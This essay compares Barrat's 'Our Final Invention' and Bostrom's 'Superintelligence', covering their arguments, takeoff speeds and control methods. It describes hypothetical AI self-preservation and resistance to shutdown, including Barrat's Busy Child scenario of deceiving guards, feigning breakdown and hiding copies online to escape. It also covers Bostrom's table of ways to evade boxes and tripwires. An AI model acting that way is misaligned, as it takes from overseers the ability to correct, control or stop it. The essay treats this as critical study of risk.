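# James Barrat's Our Final Invention and Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence compared

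## The two books and where their material came from

James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), published nine months apart, are non-fiction books about the possibility that people will build machines far more intelligent than themselves and then fail to control them. Barrat is an American maker of television documentaries and Bostrom a philosopher at Oxford. They give much the same warnings, but Barrat worked mostly by talking to people and Bostrom mostly by reading and reasoning.

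Both books rely on a few technical terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks, unlike a program that can only play chess. Bostrom usually calls this "human-level machine intelligence". Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all areas. Barrat uses his term, artificial superintelligence (ASI), a little more loosely for any AI smarter than a human, though the machine in his opening scenario is a thousand times smarter. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. An intelligence explosion is the rapid, self-reinforcing rise in intelligence that might begin once a machine can design better machines.

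Thomas Dunne Books, an imprint of St. Martin's Press, published *Our Final Invention* in New York on October 1, 2013. The hardback has 336 pages and sixteen chapters. In the first chapter, Barrat imagines an AI called the Busy Child, which improves itself on an isolated supercomputer and looks for a way out. Later chapters cover self-improving programs, the drives such programs might have, the history of the intelligence explosion, and the forecasts of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Barrat says he wrote the book "to warn you that artificial intelligence could drive mankind into extinction", and he thinks this outcome is likely unless people start preparing very carefully.

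Barrat came to the subject as a filmmaker. For two decades he had made films for National Geographic, Discovery, PBS and other broadcasters, including *The Gospel of Judas* and *Herod's Lost Tomb*. According to Danaylov (2013), in *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention*, he interviewed Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke in 2000 for a film about Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Barrat was already interested in AI and was optimistic about it at the time. Kurzweil and Brooks were cheerful about sharing the planet with intelligent machines, but Clarke was pessimistic and told Barrat, "Intelligence will win out." Macmillan Speakers, the agency that represents Barrat as a lecturer, traces the book to Clarke's pessimism.

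Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. The first edition has 328 numbered pages and fifteen chapters. Bostrom was then a professor in Oxford's philosophy faculty and director of the university's Future of Humanity Institute. He says he aims to understand the challenge that superintelligence would present and how people might best respond. The opening chapters cover the routes to human-level machines, with some discussion of timing. Most of the book is about what happens after that, including how an intelligence explosion would unfold, what a superintelligence could do, what goals it would have, and how its makers might shape it beforehand. Bostrom says in the preface that no part of his argument depends on a breakthrough being near.

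### The argument they share

Stripped of scenarios and qualifications, both books rest on five premises:

1. People will probably build machines with human-level general intelligence. Barrat expects this "perhaps within your lifetime"; Bostrom thinks it somewhat likely this century.
2. Much more intelligent machines may follow soon after, because designing better machines is itself work that an intelligent machine could do.
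3. Intelligence does not bring benevolence. Barrat's reason is that a machine will not have evolved in surroundings that reward empathy. Bostrom argues for a more general claim, the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.
4. Almost any goal gives a machine reason to take resources and to resist being stopped, since it needs resources to achieve the goal and cannot pursue it once someone has switched it off.
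5. Nobody can safely add control afterwards. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to prevent its makers from changing them.

The conclusion is that we should expect disaster unless someone works out beforehand how to make such a machine do what its makers intend. The second and fifth premises depend heavily on each other. If machines passed human ability slowly, over decades, their makers would have many chances to notice and correct a bad design, and "afterwards" would not arrive all at once. Bostrom's remark that humanity will probably get only one chance depends on the first superintelligence being too strong to replace.

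That strength is a sixth premise. An argument map hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, lists it separately as the claim that an early superintelligence would have the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on earth, including people, under its control. Without this premise, the others lead only to a machine at odds with its makers, which is a serious problem but need not kill anyone. Bostrom devotes a chapter to the premise, while Barrat supplies it through a story in which the escaped machine hides copies of itself online and seizes power and water systems.

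### Interviews and papers

Barrat's evidence comes largely from interviews. Besides Kurzweil, Brooks and Clarke, he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on making advanced AI safe at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose account of the "basic drives" of AI systems underlies the fourth premise. An interviewer can find out how confident researchers are and sometimes learns things they would never put in a paper. But the interviewer chooses whom to talk to, and may be persuaded by someone who is wrong.

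Bostrom works from papers, expert surveys and long endnotes. His bibliography takes up twenty pages and ranges from embryo selection and brain scanning to the history of the atomic bomb and the economics of the American horse industry. The entries on brains or economic growth report measurements, but many of those on superintelligence itself are conceptual papers (several by Bostrom), unpublished manuscripts and blog posts, including reader comments on the website Less Wrong. In 2014 nobody had a superintelligence to run experiments on, so Bostrom's central claims depend on his reasoning and gain little support from the length and breadth of the bibliography.

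The division between reporter and scholar is only partial. In the paperback edition, Barrat's references fill 42 pages, about as many as Bostrom's endnotes. Bostrom thanks sixty people for extensive discussions, including Elon Musk, the chess champion Garry Kasparov and Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind. He also draws on someone else's published interviews with about two dozen AI researchers. Barrat introduces readers to the people making the claims, so they can judge how far to trust them, while Bostrom mostly absorbs his conversations into his argument, which readers have to judge on its own.

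James Barrat, a filmmaker, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, reached the same alarming conclusion by different routes, but not independently, because Barrat drew on Bostrom's work. In his first chapter, Barrat warns against anthropomorphism, the habit of ascribing human motives to things that lack them, and supports the warning by quoting "Oxford University ethicist Nick Bostrom", who wrote that superintelligence "is not just another technology". The quotation comes from Bostrom's earlier writing, as *Superintelligence* had not yet been published.

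The two authors also learned from the same people. Barrat titles one chapter "Four Basic Drives", after Omohundro's idea, and Bostrom lists three of Omohundro's papers, dated 2007 to 2012. Barrat interviewed Yudkowsky, and Bostrom had written a chapter on the ethics of AI with him and thanks him in his acknowledgments. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, disclosed in his Scientific American review of Barrat's book that it cites his research and discusses MIRI heavily, and that he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI. Bostrom also cites Baum. The publisher's page for Barrat's book carries praise from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the philosopher Huw Price and MIRI's director Luke Muehlhauser, all of whom Bostrom names in his acknowledgments.

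Bostrom's book does not mention Barrat. Its alphabetical bibliography goes straight from Barber to Bartels. The omission was not necessarily deliberate. Bostrom lists popular books on the subject by Kurzweil and the economist James Miller, so he had no rule against them. He may have been finishing his manuscript when *Our Final Invention* appeared, since he was still consulting websites on October 26, 2013, less than four weeks after it went on sale.

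Because the two books share sources, an error in one of those sources would pass into both. If Omohundro is wrong about drives, so are Barrat and Bostrom, and their agreement is no evidence that he is right. Barrat's verdict does carry some weight of its own, because he began as an optimist with no position in the field to defend, heard Kurzweil make the case for optimism in person, and still sided with the people who were worried. This shows that the argument could persuade an attentive outsider, but not that it is sound.

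### I. J. Good's passage, and what Barrat found in Virginia

Both Barrat and Bostrom use I. J. Good's 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", which is the source of the idea of an intelligence explosion. Only Barrat went to find out more about Good, a mathematician who served as chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War and later taught at Virginia Tech in Blacksburg, Virginia.

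Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concludes that people who had built one such machine would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

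In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a long excerpt from his seventh chapter, Barrat calls Good's argument "a simple and elegant proof", which seems too generous. Good's machine is by definition a better designer than people are, but it does not follow that it can improve much on itself, or that each new generation will gain as much as the one before. Bostrom more carefully presents the passage as perhaps the first statement of the scenario's essentials, and leaves the question of speed to a later chapter.

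Bostrom also quotes the passage with its closing proviso intact. Barrat first quotes it without the proviso, then restores the proviso to support his complaint that writers almost always drop it. He also includes the paper's opening sentence, which Bostrom leaves out: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." With that sentence, the paper reads as a recommendation. On Barrat's interpretation, Good thought that the arms race, pollution and war had outrun human thinking and that only better thinking could save people from them. Barrat also points out that the proviso is strange, because Good expected to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so its builders would have to switch it on before they knew how to control it.

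Good died in 2009, and Barrat drove to Blacksburg to ask his friends how he had arrived at the idea. Golde Holtzman, a fellow statistician, told him that three things stirred Good's feelings: the war, the Holocaust, and the British state's treatment of Turing, whom a court had convicted for a homosexual relationship. Barrat speculates from this that Good connected the code-breaking machines that helped to save Britain with a thinking machine that might save everyone, though he admits that the connection is not direct. A firmer explanation in his chapter comes from a published interview in 1996, in which Good told a former pupil that his work on artificial neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, had moved him to write the paper. IBM had asked him in 1960 to evaluate an early one, the Perceptron.

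Barrat asked Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend of some thirty years, whether Good had ever talked about the intelligence explosion. She recalled that he had changed his mind about it, but couldn't remember the occasion until Barrat's last day in town. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society had given Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote playfully in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, and Barrat thinks probably only Pendleton knew it existed. She gave Barrat a copy.

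In the note, Good recalls the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, says he wrote it during the Cold War, and writes that he now suspects "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". His reason is that, because of international competition, "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and he adds that he thinks we are lemmings.

This was not in the published literature. Bostrom knew Good's work well and lists four of his publications, including a 1970 article on the social repercussions of computers, but the latest, "Ethical Machines", appeared in 1982, sixteen years before the note. Barrat had always considered Good an optimist. He learned otherwise only because he visited, asked a patient question, and had help from an assistant who had kept the papers.

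It is unclear how much the correction proves. Good wrote that he "suspects" it in a light-hearted biographical sketch, and Barrat overstates this in his first chapter by saying Good had "concluded" that superintelligence is our greatest threat. Good assumed in both 1965 and 1998 that ultraintelligent machines were possible, and changed his mind only about what they would do to us. He had also seen the danger from the start, or he would not have written the proviso. Anyone who cites him as an authority for the pessimistic view has to explain why the Good of 1998 deserves more trust than the Good of 1965, who had just come from studying the most advanced learning machine of his day. But because of the note, those who hold the hopeful view can no longer claim his support.

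Good's reason concerns governments more than machines. He asserts in one sentence, without arguing for it, that rivals who fear one another will build the machine even if each would prefer that nobody did. Bostrom's bibliography does not appear to list Good's note, but his fourteenth chapter addresses the same worry, with a section on the perils of racing and a small mathematical model of competing teams whose assumptions readers can check.

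## How fast machines could overtake people

The sooner machines reach human level and the faster they then surpass it, the less time rivals racing to build a superintelligent machine would have to reach an agreement. The date also determines how long people have to prepare, and the speed determines whether they could still correct a mistake. Bostrom is cautious in predicting the date and bolder in predicting the speed, while Barrat is fairly bold about both.

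### When human-level machines might arrive

Bostrom takes his dates from a questionnaire that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, assuming nothing seriously disrupted science in the meantime. The medians for the four groups combined were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

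The survey's medians depend partly on who answered. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 170 of the 549 people approached replied. Of those, 72 had attended AGI conferences in Oxford, and they gave the earliest medians for both the 50% and the 90% dates, as one might expect of people committed to building AGI. Only 29 replies came from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers. The medians also don't show how late some of the estimates were. The mean date for a 50% chance was 2081, four decades after the median, and 28 respondents ticked "never" for the 90% date. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of the averages.

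Bostrom thinks the medians give too little weight to later dates, and a 10% chance that no human-level machine exists by 2075, or even by 2100, seems too low to him. He observes that forecasters have placed such machines about twenty years away since the 1940s. Twenty years is near enough to attract attention, far enough away to allow for breakthroughs nobody can yet picture, and about as long as a forecaster's remaining career. He concludes only that nobody knows how hard the remaining problems are, not that the machines will never come.

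According to the publisher's description of *Our Final Invention*, AI could match and then surpass human intelligence "in as little as a decade." Barrat is more careful in the first chapter, where he says that some of the people building such systems hope to succeed within "a little more than a decade."

Barrat also polled attendees of the 2011 AGI-11 conference with the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel. They emailed two questions after the conference and got 60 replies from more than 200 registrations, as Mills recounts in *AGI-11 survey*. Nearly half of the respondents expected AGI before 2030, and nearly 90% expected it before 2100. Respondents could define AGI as they liked, and each had to choose a single period, so the poll does not show how sure anyone was. Many complained about the choice of options. Barrat's sample resembles the most optimistic of Bostrom's four groups, but his questions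 were cruder. About 85% of the respondents also thought AGI would be good for humanity, which is awkward for Barrat's argument.

A decade after Bostrom's survey, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues conducted a much larger one, questioning 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023. Together, the researchers estimated a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task. The 50% date was thirteen years earlier than in a 2022 survey. It is still seven years later than Bostrom's combined median, but that does not mean researchers had become more doubtful, because beating people at every task is a much harder test than doing most jobs as well as a typical person.

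### From human level to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom also asked how long it would take to get from human-level machines to superintelligence. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that it would happen within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. The most cited researchers gave 5% and 50%. Bostrom again disagrees with the experts, but in the opposite direction from before, and thinks a quick transition is more likely than they do.

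Bostrom calls this transition a takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely but does not rule out a slow one. The speed matters because people need time to respond. Bostrom gives the example of the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe about a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes. An automatic safeguard halted trading in one heavily traded futures contract for five seconds, and prices then steadied. No human supervisor could have acted so quickly, so the safeguard had to be in place beforehand.

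Bostrom's argument for speed rests on the relation dI/dt = O/R. The rate at which a system's intelligence (I) grows equals optimization power (O), the effort going into improving it, divided by recalcitrance (R), the system's resistance to improvement. In *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to Bostrom's fourth chapter written for an online reading group, Katja Grace (2014) points out that the relation is true by definition. It can't be used to make predictions without assumptions about how O and R will change.

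Bostrom expects optimization power, the effort put into improving the machine, to rise, and recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it, to stay level or fall. A machine near human level would attract money and researchers, which would increase the effort. Recalcitrance might be low because a project could buy much more hardware, because the machine could quickly read what people have already written, or because one last insight might make everything else work. The system then reaches what he calls the crossover, after which most of its further improvement comes from its own work rather than its makers'. From then on, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next.

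Crossover is hard to reach, as Grace illustrates with Google. If the company made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would arrive only very slightly sooner. The feedback becomes strong only when a project's product does most of the project's work.

A fast takeoff could give the leading project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. A project with a three-month lead would finish a three-day takeoff before its rivals began theirs, but the same lead would matter little if takeoff lasted thirty years. Barrat reaches the same conclusion as Bostrom without the intermediate step, writing that the first self-improving AI to get out of its box "is already the winner".

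In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would produce only a modest fraction of world output even if its productivity rose 10,000-fold. After a 1,000-fold rise, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Another reader replied that a project doesn't need to outproduce the world if it can steal, or if it controls a few things that matter, such as armies. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize a rich AI company's assets than the company was to steal from others. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast rise in capability could be decisive, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

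### The Busy Child's arithmetic

Barrat gives one case of a takeoff, the Busy Child of his first chapter, but no general account of takeoff speeds. In this scenario, each rewrite of the machine's program "takes just minutes" and makes the machine 3% more intelligent, with each gain building on the ones before. Within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human.

These calculations are this report's own, not Barrat's or Bostrom's. At a compounded 3% per rewrite, a thousandfold gain takes about 234 rewrites, because 1.03^234 is roughly 1,000. If the two days run from the moment the machine reaches human level, each rewrite takes about 12 minutes, so Barrat's numbers are consistent.

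In Bostrom's terms, the machine does all the work on itself, so optimization power grows in step with its intelligence. The steady 3% then requires recalcitrance to stay constant. This means the two-hundredth 3% improvement must be as easy for the smarter machine as the first was for the original. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the added difficulty cancels out the added optimization power, and each rewrite adds only 3% of the *starting* level. The table changes only recalcitrance, so the 12 minutes stay the same.

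| How recalcitrance changes | Rewrites for a thousandfold gain | Time | Bostrom's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 234 | 2 days | Fast |
| Rises with the square root of intelligence | about 2,040 | 17 days | Between fast and moderate |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 33,300 | about 285 days | Moderate |
| Rises with the square of intelligence | about 16.7 million | about 390 years | Slow |

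Barrat never mentions the assumption that makes the difference between two days and four centuries. A reader who accepts the 3% as modest has already accepted the conclusion, because compounding affects the result far more than the size of each step does. The scenario also starts after the crossover, when the Busy Child is already improving itself without help. Bostrom at least argues about how a project might reach that point.

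The Busy Child's 12-minute cycle matters too. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the time each feedback cycle takes as pivotal and neglected. It argues that the most extreme kind of growth, in which capability approaches infinity at a fixed date, is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. If the Busy Child still gained 3% per cycle but each cycle took a month, to allow for training and testing, 234 cycles would take nineteen and a half years.

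The quantity being multiplied is also hard to define. Barrat's machine checks its progress against IQ tests, but an IQ score places a person relative to other people, and it isn't clear what a thousand times the smartest human's score would mean. Bostrom has no unit of intelligence either. The table shows how sensitive the story is to its assumptions, but it doesn't show which row is right.

### Reasons to expect something slower

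Robin Hanson, an economist, accepts that machines will eventually beat people at nearly every mental task and may greatly speed up economic growth. Bostrom uses Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of similar size would make it double about every two weeks, though Bostrom puts little weight on the pattern.

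Hanson doubts that a single project could pull so far ahead of the rest. In "I Still Don't Get Foom" ("foom" is slang for a sudden explosion), a 2014 blog post collected in *Our Future*, he argues that "intelligence" is a name for doing well across many mental tasks, and that a broadly capable system would need thousands of good software modules. People all over the world improve such modules and sell them to one another. A project that kept its improvements secret would lose the revenue it needed to grow, and better software would also help its rivals write better software.

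Hanson complains that Bostrom hardly mentions this problem. Bostrom comes closest to a reply when he suggests that a single missing insight could make a system work all at once. His example is chess, which many people thought would require general intelligence until a fairly simple special-purpose algorithm proved sufficient. But he admits that problems more often turn out harder than they looked. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that most innovation consists of many little things, with a few occasional bigger ones. Bostrom's suggestion requires only one of the bigger ones, but it would have to be very big.

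Hanson's objection applies more strongly to Barrat's scenario than to Bostrom's. Bostrom's leading project could be large, with money and outside contacts. The makers of Barrat's Busy Child disconnect it from every network as the intelligence explosion begins, so one machine has to out-innovate the whole world using only what it already has. Hanson also thought in 2014 that software might need centuries to rival the human mind. That forecast looks much less plausible now, but his point about unevenness does not depend on it.

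Grace questions whether more effort brings much faster progress. She looked at renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980 after an oil crisis, and found surprisingly little relation between the funding and several measures of technical progress, some of which plotted as almost straight lines. This was one example, which she had not examined further. Bostrom can answer that his strongest feedback comes after the crossover, when the machine's own work matters more than its budget, and Barrat's scenario has no funding stage. Even so, if extra human effort produces little extra progress, both authors need to explain why extra machine effort would produce much more.

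Grace's other objection seems to me stronger than the evidence about funding, but it concerns only Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. If cheap hardware and a vast library of text help a machine become more intelligent, its makers will probably have used both to reach human level, and will not have a large unused supply left at that point. Grace argues that Bostrom does not make the case for a fast takeoff in the chapter, not that one is impossible.

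Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who has since become a prominent voice warning about AI risk, suggested in 2015 that research might hit "a kind of wall". Brundage's *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* quotes him as saying that exponentially growing complexity might limit both machines and people, and might explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their bigger brains. Computers might then become as smart as people and have quicker access to knowledge, but go no further. If Bengio's hypothesis is right, the difficulty of making a machine smarter, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, grows faster than any machine's efforts to overcome it, and both books are wrong about an intelligence explosion.

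Bostrom thinks machine progress is unlikely to hit a limit right at human intelligence. Following Yudkowsky, he argues that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, and that people are merely the first animals clever enough to build a civilization. This is a good reason to doubt a limit exactly at our level, but no reason to doubt one somewhat above it.

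In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), Sebastian Benthall attacks the relation itself. He writes optimization power as αI + β, where αI is the machine's contribution and β is that of outside researchers. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, growth settles to a steady rate and, he says, there is no explosion. His claim that Bostrom never considers rising recalcitrance is unfair. According to Grace's summary of the chapter, Bostrom expects diminishing returns from better diet, drugs and genetic selection, and eventually from software copies of human brains. But Bostrom doubts that diminishing returns would set in soon enough for AI.

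Steady growth can also be fast. In the third row of the table, which is Benthall's case with no outside help, the machine still becomes a thousand times more intelligent in about nine months. To rule out danger, and not only an explosion, he would also have to show that the steady rate is low.

Benthall's second argument concerns prediction, which he treats as part of any kind of intelligence. A machine that predicts by updating probabilities on evidence can improve in four ways: by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. Its calculations can't be more accurate than perfect, and its hardware limits their speed. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions without evidence, and new data has to come from outside the machine. There is therefore a limit to how much it can improve its predictions by rewriting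 its own program.

Bostrom can reply that his machine may buy hardware and collect data. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, likewise distinguishes feedback through software alone from feedback that also includes better chip designs and more chip factories. Barrat's Busy Child can't buy hardware or collect new data. It is sealed in with a fixed computer that Barrat rates at about twice the speed of a human brain, so nearly all of its thousandfold gain has to come from better software and data it has already collected. Benthall's argument against Bostrom therefore fits Barrat's machine more closely.

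The limits Benthall describes may be too distant to matter. Bostrom explains that perfect Bayesian updating is far beyond any physical computer, and describes AI as a search for workable shortcuts. That leaves room for enormous improvement before machines reach the limit. Benthall concedes that his argument is not decisive.

### Machines doing AI research in 2026

In 2014 nobody had seen a machine do much AI research. By August 2026, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, people were increasingly using AI to help with it. Researchers in the 2023 survey by Stein-Perlman and colleagues had expected some of this. They gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose.

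This supports the premise Barrat and Bostrom both took from Good, that machines could design machines, and makes the feedback loop hard to dismiss as science fiction. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* holds that the loop might produce an explosion only under certain conditions, and describes a neglected kind of growth that is faster than exponential but never heads towards infinity at a fixed date. Barrat's Busy Child grows by a constant 3% every 12 minutes. This is ordinary exponential growth, doubling roughly every five hours, so ruling out the steepest curves would not by itself make his scenario slow.

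The growing use of AI in research doesn't show how recalcitrance behaves either. Successive models improve partly because people spend more on them and partly because earlier models help. To locate the crossover, we would need to know how much of the improvement would remain if the human researchers stopped working.

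## Why such a machine would be dangerous, and whether it could be controlled

A fast takeoff would leave people little time to correct a superintelligence. Barrat and Bostrom both expect that it would need correcting unless its makers prepare very carefully, because machines with quite different goals would find the same few things useful. They differ more about control. Barrat mostly argues that people could not keep such a machine confined, while Bostrom goes through the possible methods of control to look for any that might work.

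### Four drives and five goals

Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued from microeconomics that self-improving systems would show four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Barrat adopts all four. In a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*, he explains that nobody has to program them in, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would develop them to avoid predictable obstacles to its goals. Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot that, unless its designers take special precautions, will resist being switched off and try to copy itself onto other machines.

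Bostrom lists five such goals, which he calls convergent because agents with very different final goals would arrive at them. They match Barrat's list only approximately in the third and fourth rows.

| Barrat, following Omohundro | Bostrom | Why it helps with almost any goal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Self-preservation | A machine that no longer exists cannot pursue its goal |
| Resource acquisition | Resource acquisition | Most projects go better with more energy, matter or money |
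| Efficiency | Technological perfection | Less waste leaves more for the goal |
| Creativity | Cognitive enhancement | Better thinking finds better ways to reach the goal |
| No separate drive | Goal-content integrity | A machine whose goal changes will stop pursuing the present one |

Goal-content integrity is why Bostrom doubts that people could later repair a badly chosen goal. Barrat doesn't use the term, but he too doubts that a superintelligence would let its makers alter its program unless it was certain the changes would bring it closer to its goals. Yet he also doubts that good goals would last. John (2016), in *James Barrat's "Our Final Invention"*, quotes him as saying that permanent safe goals, meant to survive many rounds of self-improvement, seem "wishful". Both doubts could be right if a machine tried to protect its goals and failed. But Bostrom's hopes for control depend on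 a superintelligence protecting a good goal as firmly as a bad one, and if Barrat is right, giving it a good goal at the start might not be enough.

Neither list shows that the machine's final goal would be bad, since a machine devoted to human welfare would also have reason to survive and gather resources. To argue that the goal could be bad, Bostrom needs the orthogonality thesis, which holds that great intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Brundage illustrates it with an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose only final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard for the rest of its life. Such a goal would be very odd in a person, but it is not contradictory. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

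The grass counter also shows how the two ideas combine. It has reason to stop people from mowing the lawn, cutting off its electricity or giving it other work, even though it isn't hostile to them. This hardly matters while the machine is weak, but a superintelligent grass counter might be able to prevent all three permanently.

Barrat makes the drives depend on self-awareness, which Bostrom's argument does not require. In his first chapter, Barrat writes that an AI will go to great lengths to fulfill its goals "once it is self-aware", and he infers that the Busy Child is self-aware from its ability to improve itself. This inference is reasonable if "self-aware" means that the machine has an accurate description of its own workings. It does not follow that the machine is conscious, and if that is what Barrat means, anyone who doubts that machines can be conscious could dismiss the danger.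 Bostrom's machine only has to predict what would happen to its goal if someone switched it off and act on the prediction, which it could do without experiencing anything.

Barrat is also less careful about anthropomorphism than he tells his readers to be. He calls it a fallacy to expect a superintelligence to hate people and just as irrational to expect it to love them. Then, directly after quoting Bostrom's warning on the subject, he writes that the machine "will seek self-determination and freedom from humans". People often want freedom for its own sake, but on Omohundro's account a machine would have reason to escape only if escaping helped it reach its goal. Barrat says this earlier in the chapter, but he also asks readers to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice, which encourages them to attribute their own resentment to the machine. According to John, Barrat made this mistake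 in conversation with Yudkowsky, who told him he was assuming that a superintelligence would share one of his emotions; to his credit, Barrat printed the correction.

### Two objections to the drives

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reviewed Barrat's book in an essay for *The New Yorker*. He thought Barrat's case for being "at least a little worried" was strong, but objected to a suggestion Barrat had adopted from Omohundro, that a robot clever enough to play chess might also want to build a spaceship. Marcus called this presumption glib, since chess machines such as IBM's Deep Blue "haven't shown the slightest interest in acquiring resources".

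Barrat can answer that Omohundro was describing much more capable systems. Deep Blue chose chess moves and had no information about its power supply or any way to act on it, so its failure to seek resources is weak evidence of how a machine that can plan in the wider world would behave. But nobody in 2013 had such a machine to test.

Marcus did not think the objection settled the matter. He expected machines to be smarter than people at just about everything before the end of the century, and conceded that their goals could change as they got smarter. Once computers could reprogram and improve themselves, he wrote, the risk of their outwitting people in battles for resources "cannot simply be dismissed". Bostrom's argument does not require their goals to change. He argues that a machine can keep the same final goal and become dangerous because it finds more ways to pursue that goal as it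 gets smarter.

Ben Goertzel, the AGI researcher who helped Barrat with his 2011 poll, criticized Bostrom more thoroughly in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015). He agrees that superintelligence is very likely possible and might follow human-level AI within years, but he objects to how Bostrom moves from what could happen to what probably will. The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible "in principle", and Goertzel points out that the laws of thermodynamics also allow, in principle, your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, which nobody worries about. Bostrom also says that a "broad spectrum" of agents would pursue the convergent goals, without saying whether this means 10% of them or 0.01%.

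Goertzel thinks the whole space of possible minds is a poor guide to the first AGIs. People will build them, teach them and work with them, so they will not be a random sample of that space. He also doubts that powerful machines would keep their goals. A system that can create any successor it likes has more designs to choose from than a rival that can create only successors with its own identity and goals, so its descendants might win a contest for power.

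Bostrom has a good reply to the objection about random minds. He uses the orthogonality thesis to argue that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, so he only has to show that an intelligent machine could lack it. He expects bad goals for a different reason, which is that simple goals are easier to program than human values, so builders in a hurry may settle for one. The objection about successors is harder for him to answer. A system that cares about its present goal has reason not to create a rival to it, but competition could still favor systems that create such rivals. Even so, machines selected purely for power would not obviously be safer.

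Goertzel's criticism applies more strongly to Barrat because he states outright that human extinction is likely without careful preparation. He also writes that any behavior we can imagine for a superintelligence is "potentially as true as any other". If that were so, he could not call one outcome likely. To defend his forecast, he has to give up some of his claims about how unknowable advanced systems are and rely on Omohundro, who thinks we can predict some of their behavior.

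### Whether a box would hold it

The most obvious precaution is to keep the machine off networks and let it communicate only with a few trained people. Barrat's Busy Child starts out confined this way, but he argues that the people are the weak point, since the machine has to get past them only once. It could offer them wealth, cures or protection from a rival country's AI. It could also pretend to have broken down, so that they would connect it to other equipment to find the fault.

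Barrat cites Yudkowsky's AI-Box games as evidence that a confined superintelligence could persuade its guards to release it. Yudkowsky played the AI in a text conversation, and a volunteer who was determined to keep it confined played the guard. Some of the volunteers let him out. Yudkowsky has not published the conversations, so outsiders cannot tell what persuaded them, and a volunteer in a game has much less to lose than a real guard. The games do show that even a human can persuade a confident guard with words alone, but not how often a superintelligence would succeed or whether better procedures, such as requiring several people to agree, would stop it.

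Some of the Busy Child's other methods depend on details that its makers could control. It plans its escape by running many copies of itself, which Barrat later admits would be "a desperate and perhaps impossible measure" on a computer with little spare storage. Bostrom also thinks confinement can help for a time, but he doesn't think it can be the whole answer, partly because a machine that nobody dares to listen to is useless.

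### Bostrom's methods of control

Bostrom divides the possible methods of controlling a superintelligence into two groups. Capability control limits what the machine can do, and motivation selection shapes what it tries to do.

| Group | Method | What the makers do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Restrict its contact with the world | It may persuade a guard or find an overlooked channel |
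| Capability control | Incentives | Reward cooperation or penalize disobedience | It may become strong enough to seize the reward |
| Capability control | Stunting | Limit its hardware or information | Too little stunting is unsafe and too much makes it useless |
| Capability control | Tripwires | Monitor it and shut it down at signs of danger | It may learn to avoid setting them off |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Write down its goal or rules | The words may not capture what the makers meant |
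| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Give it a modest goal with little effect on the world | "Little effect" is hard to define |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Give it a procedure for working out the right values | The makers must still get the procedure right |
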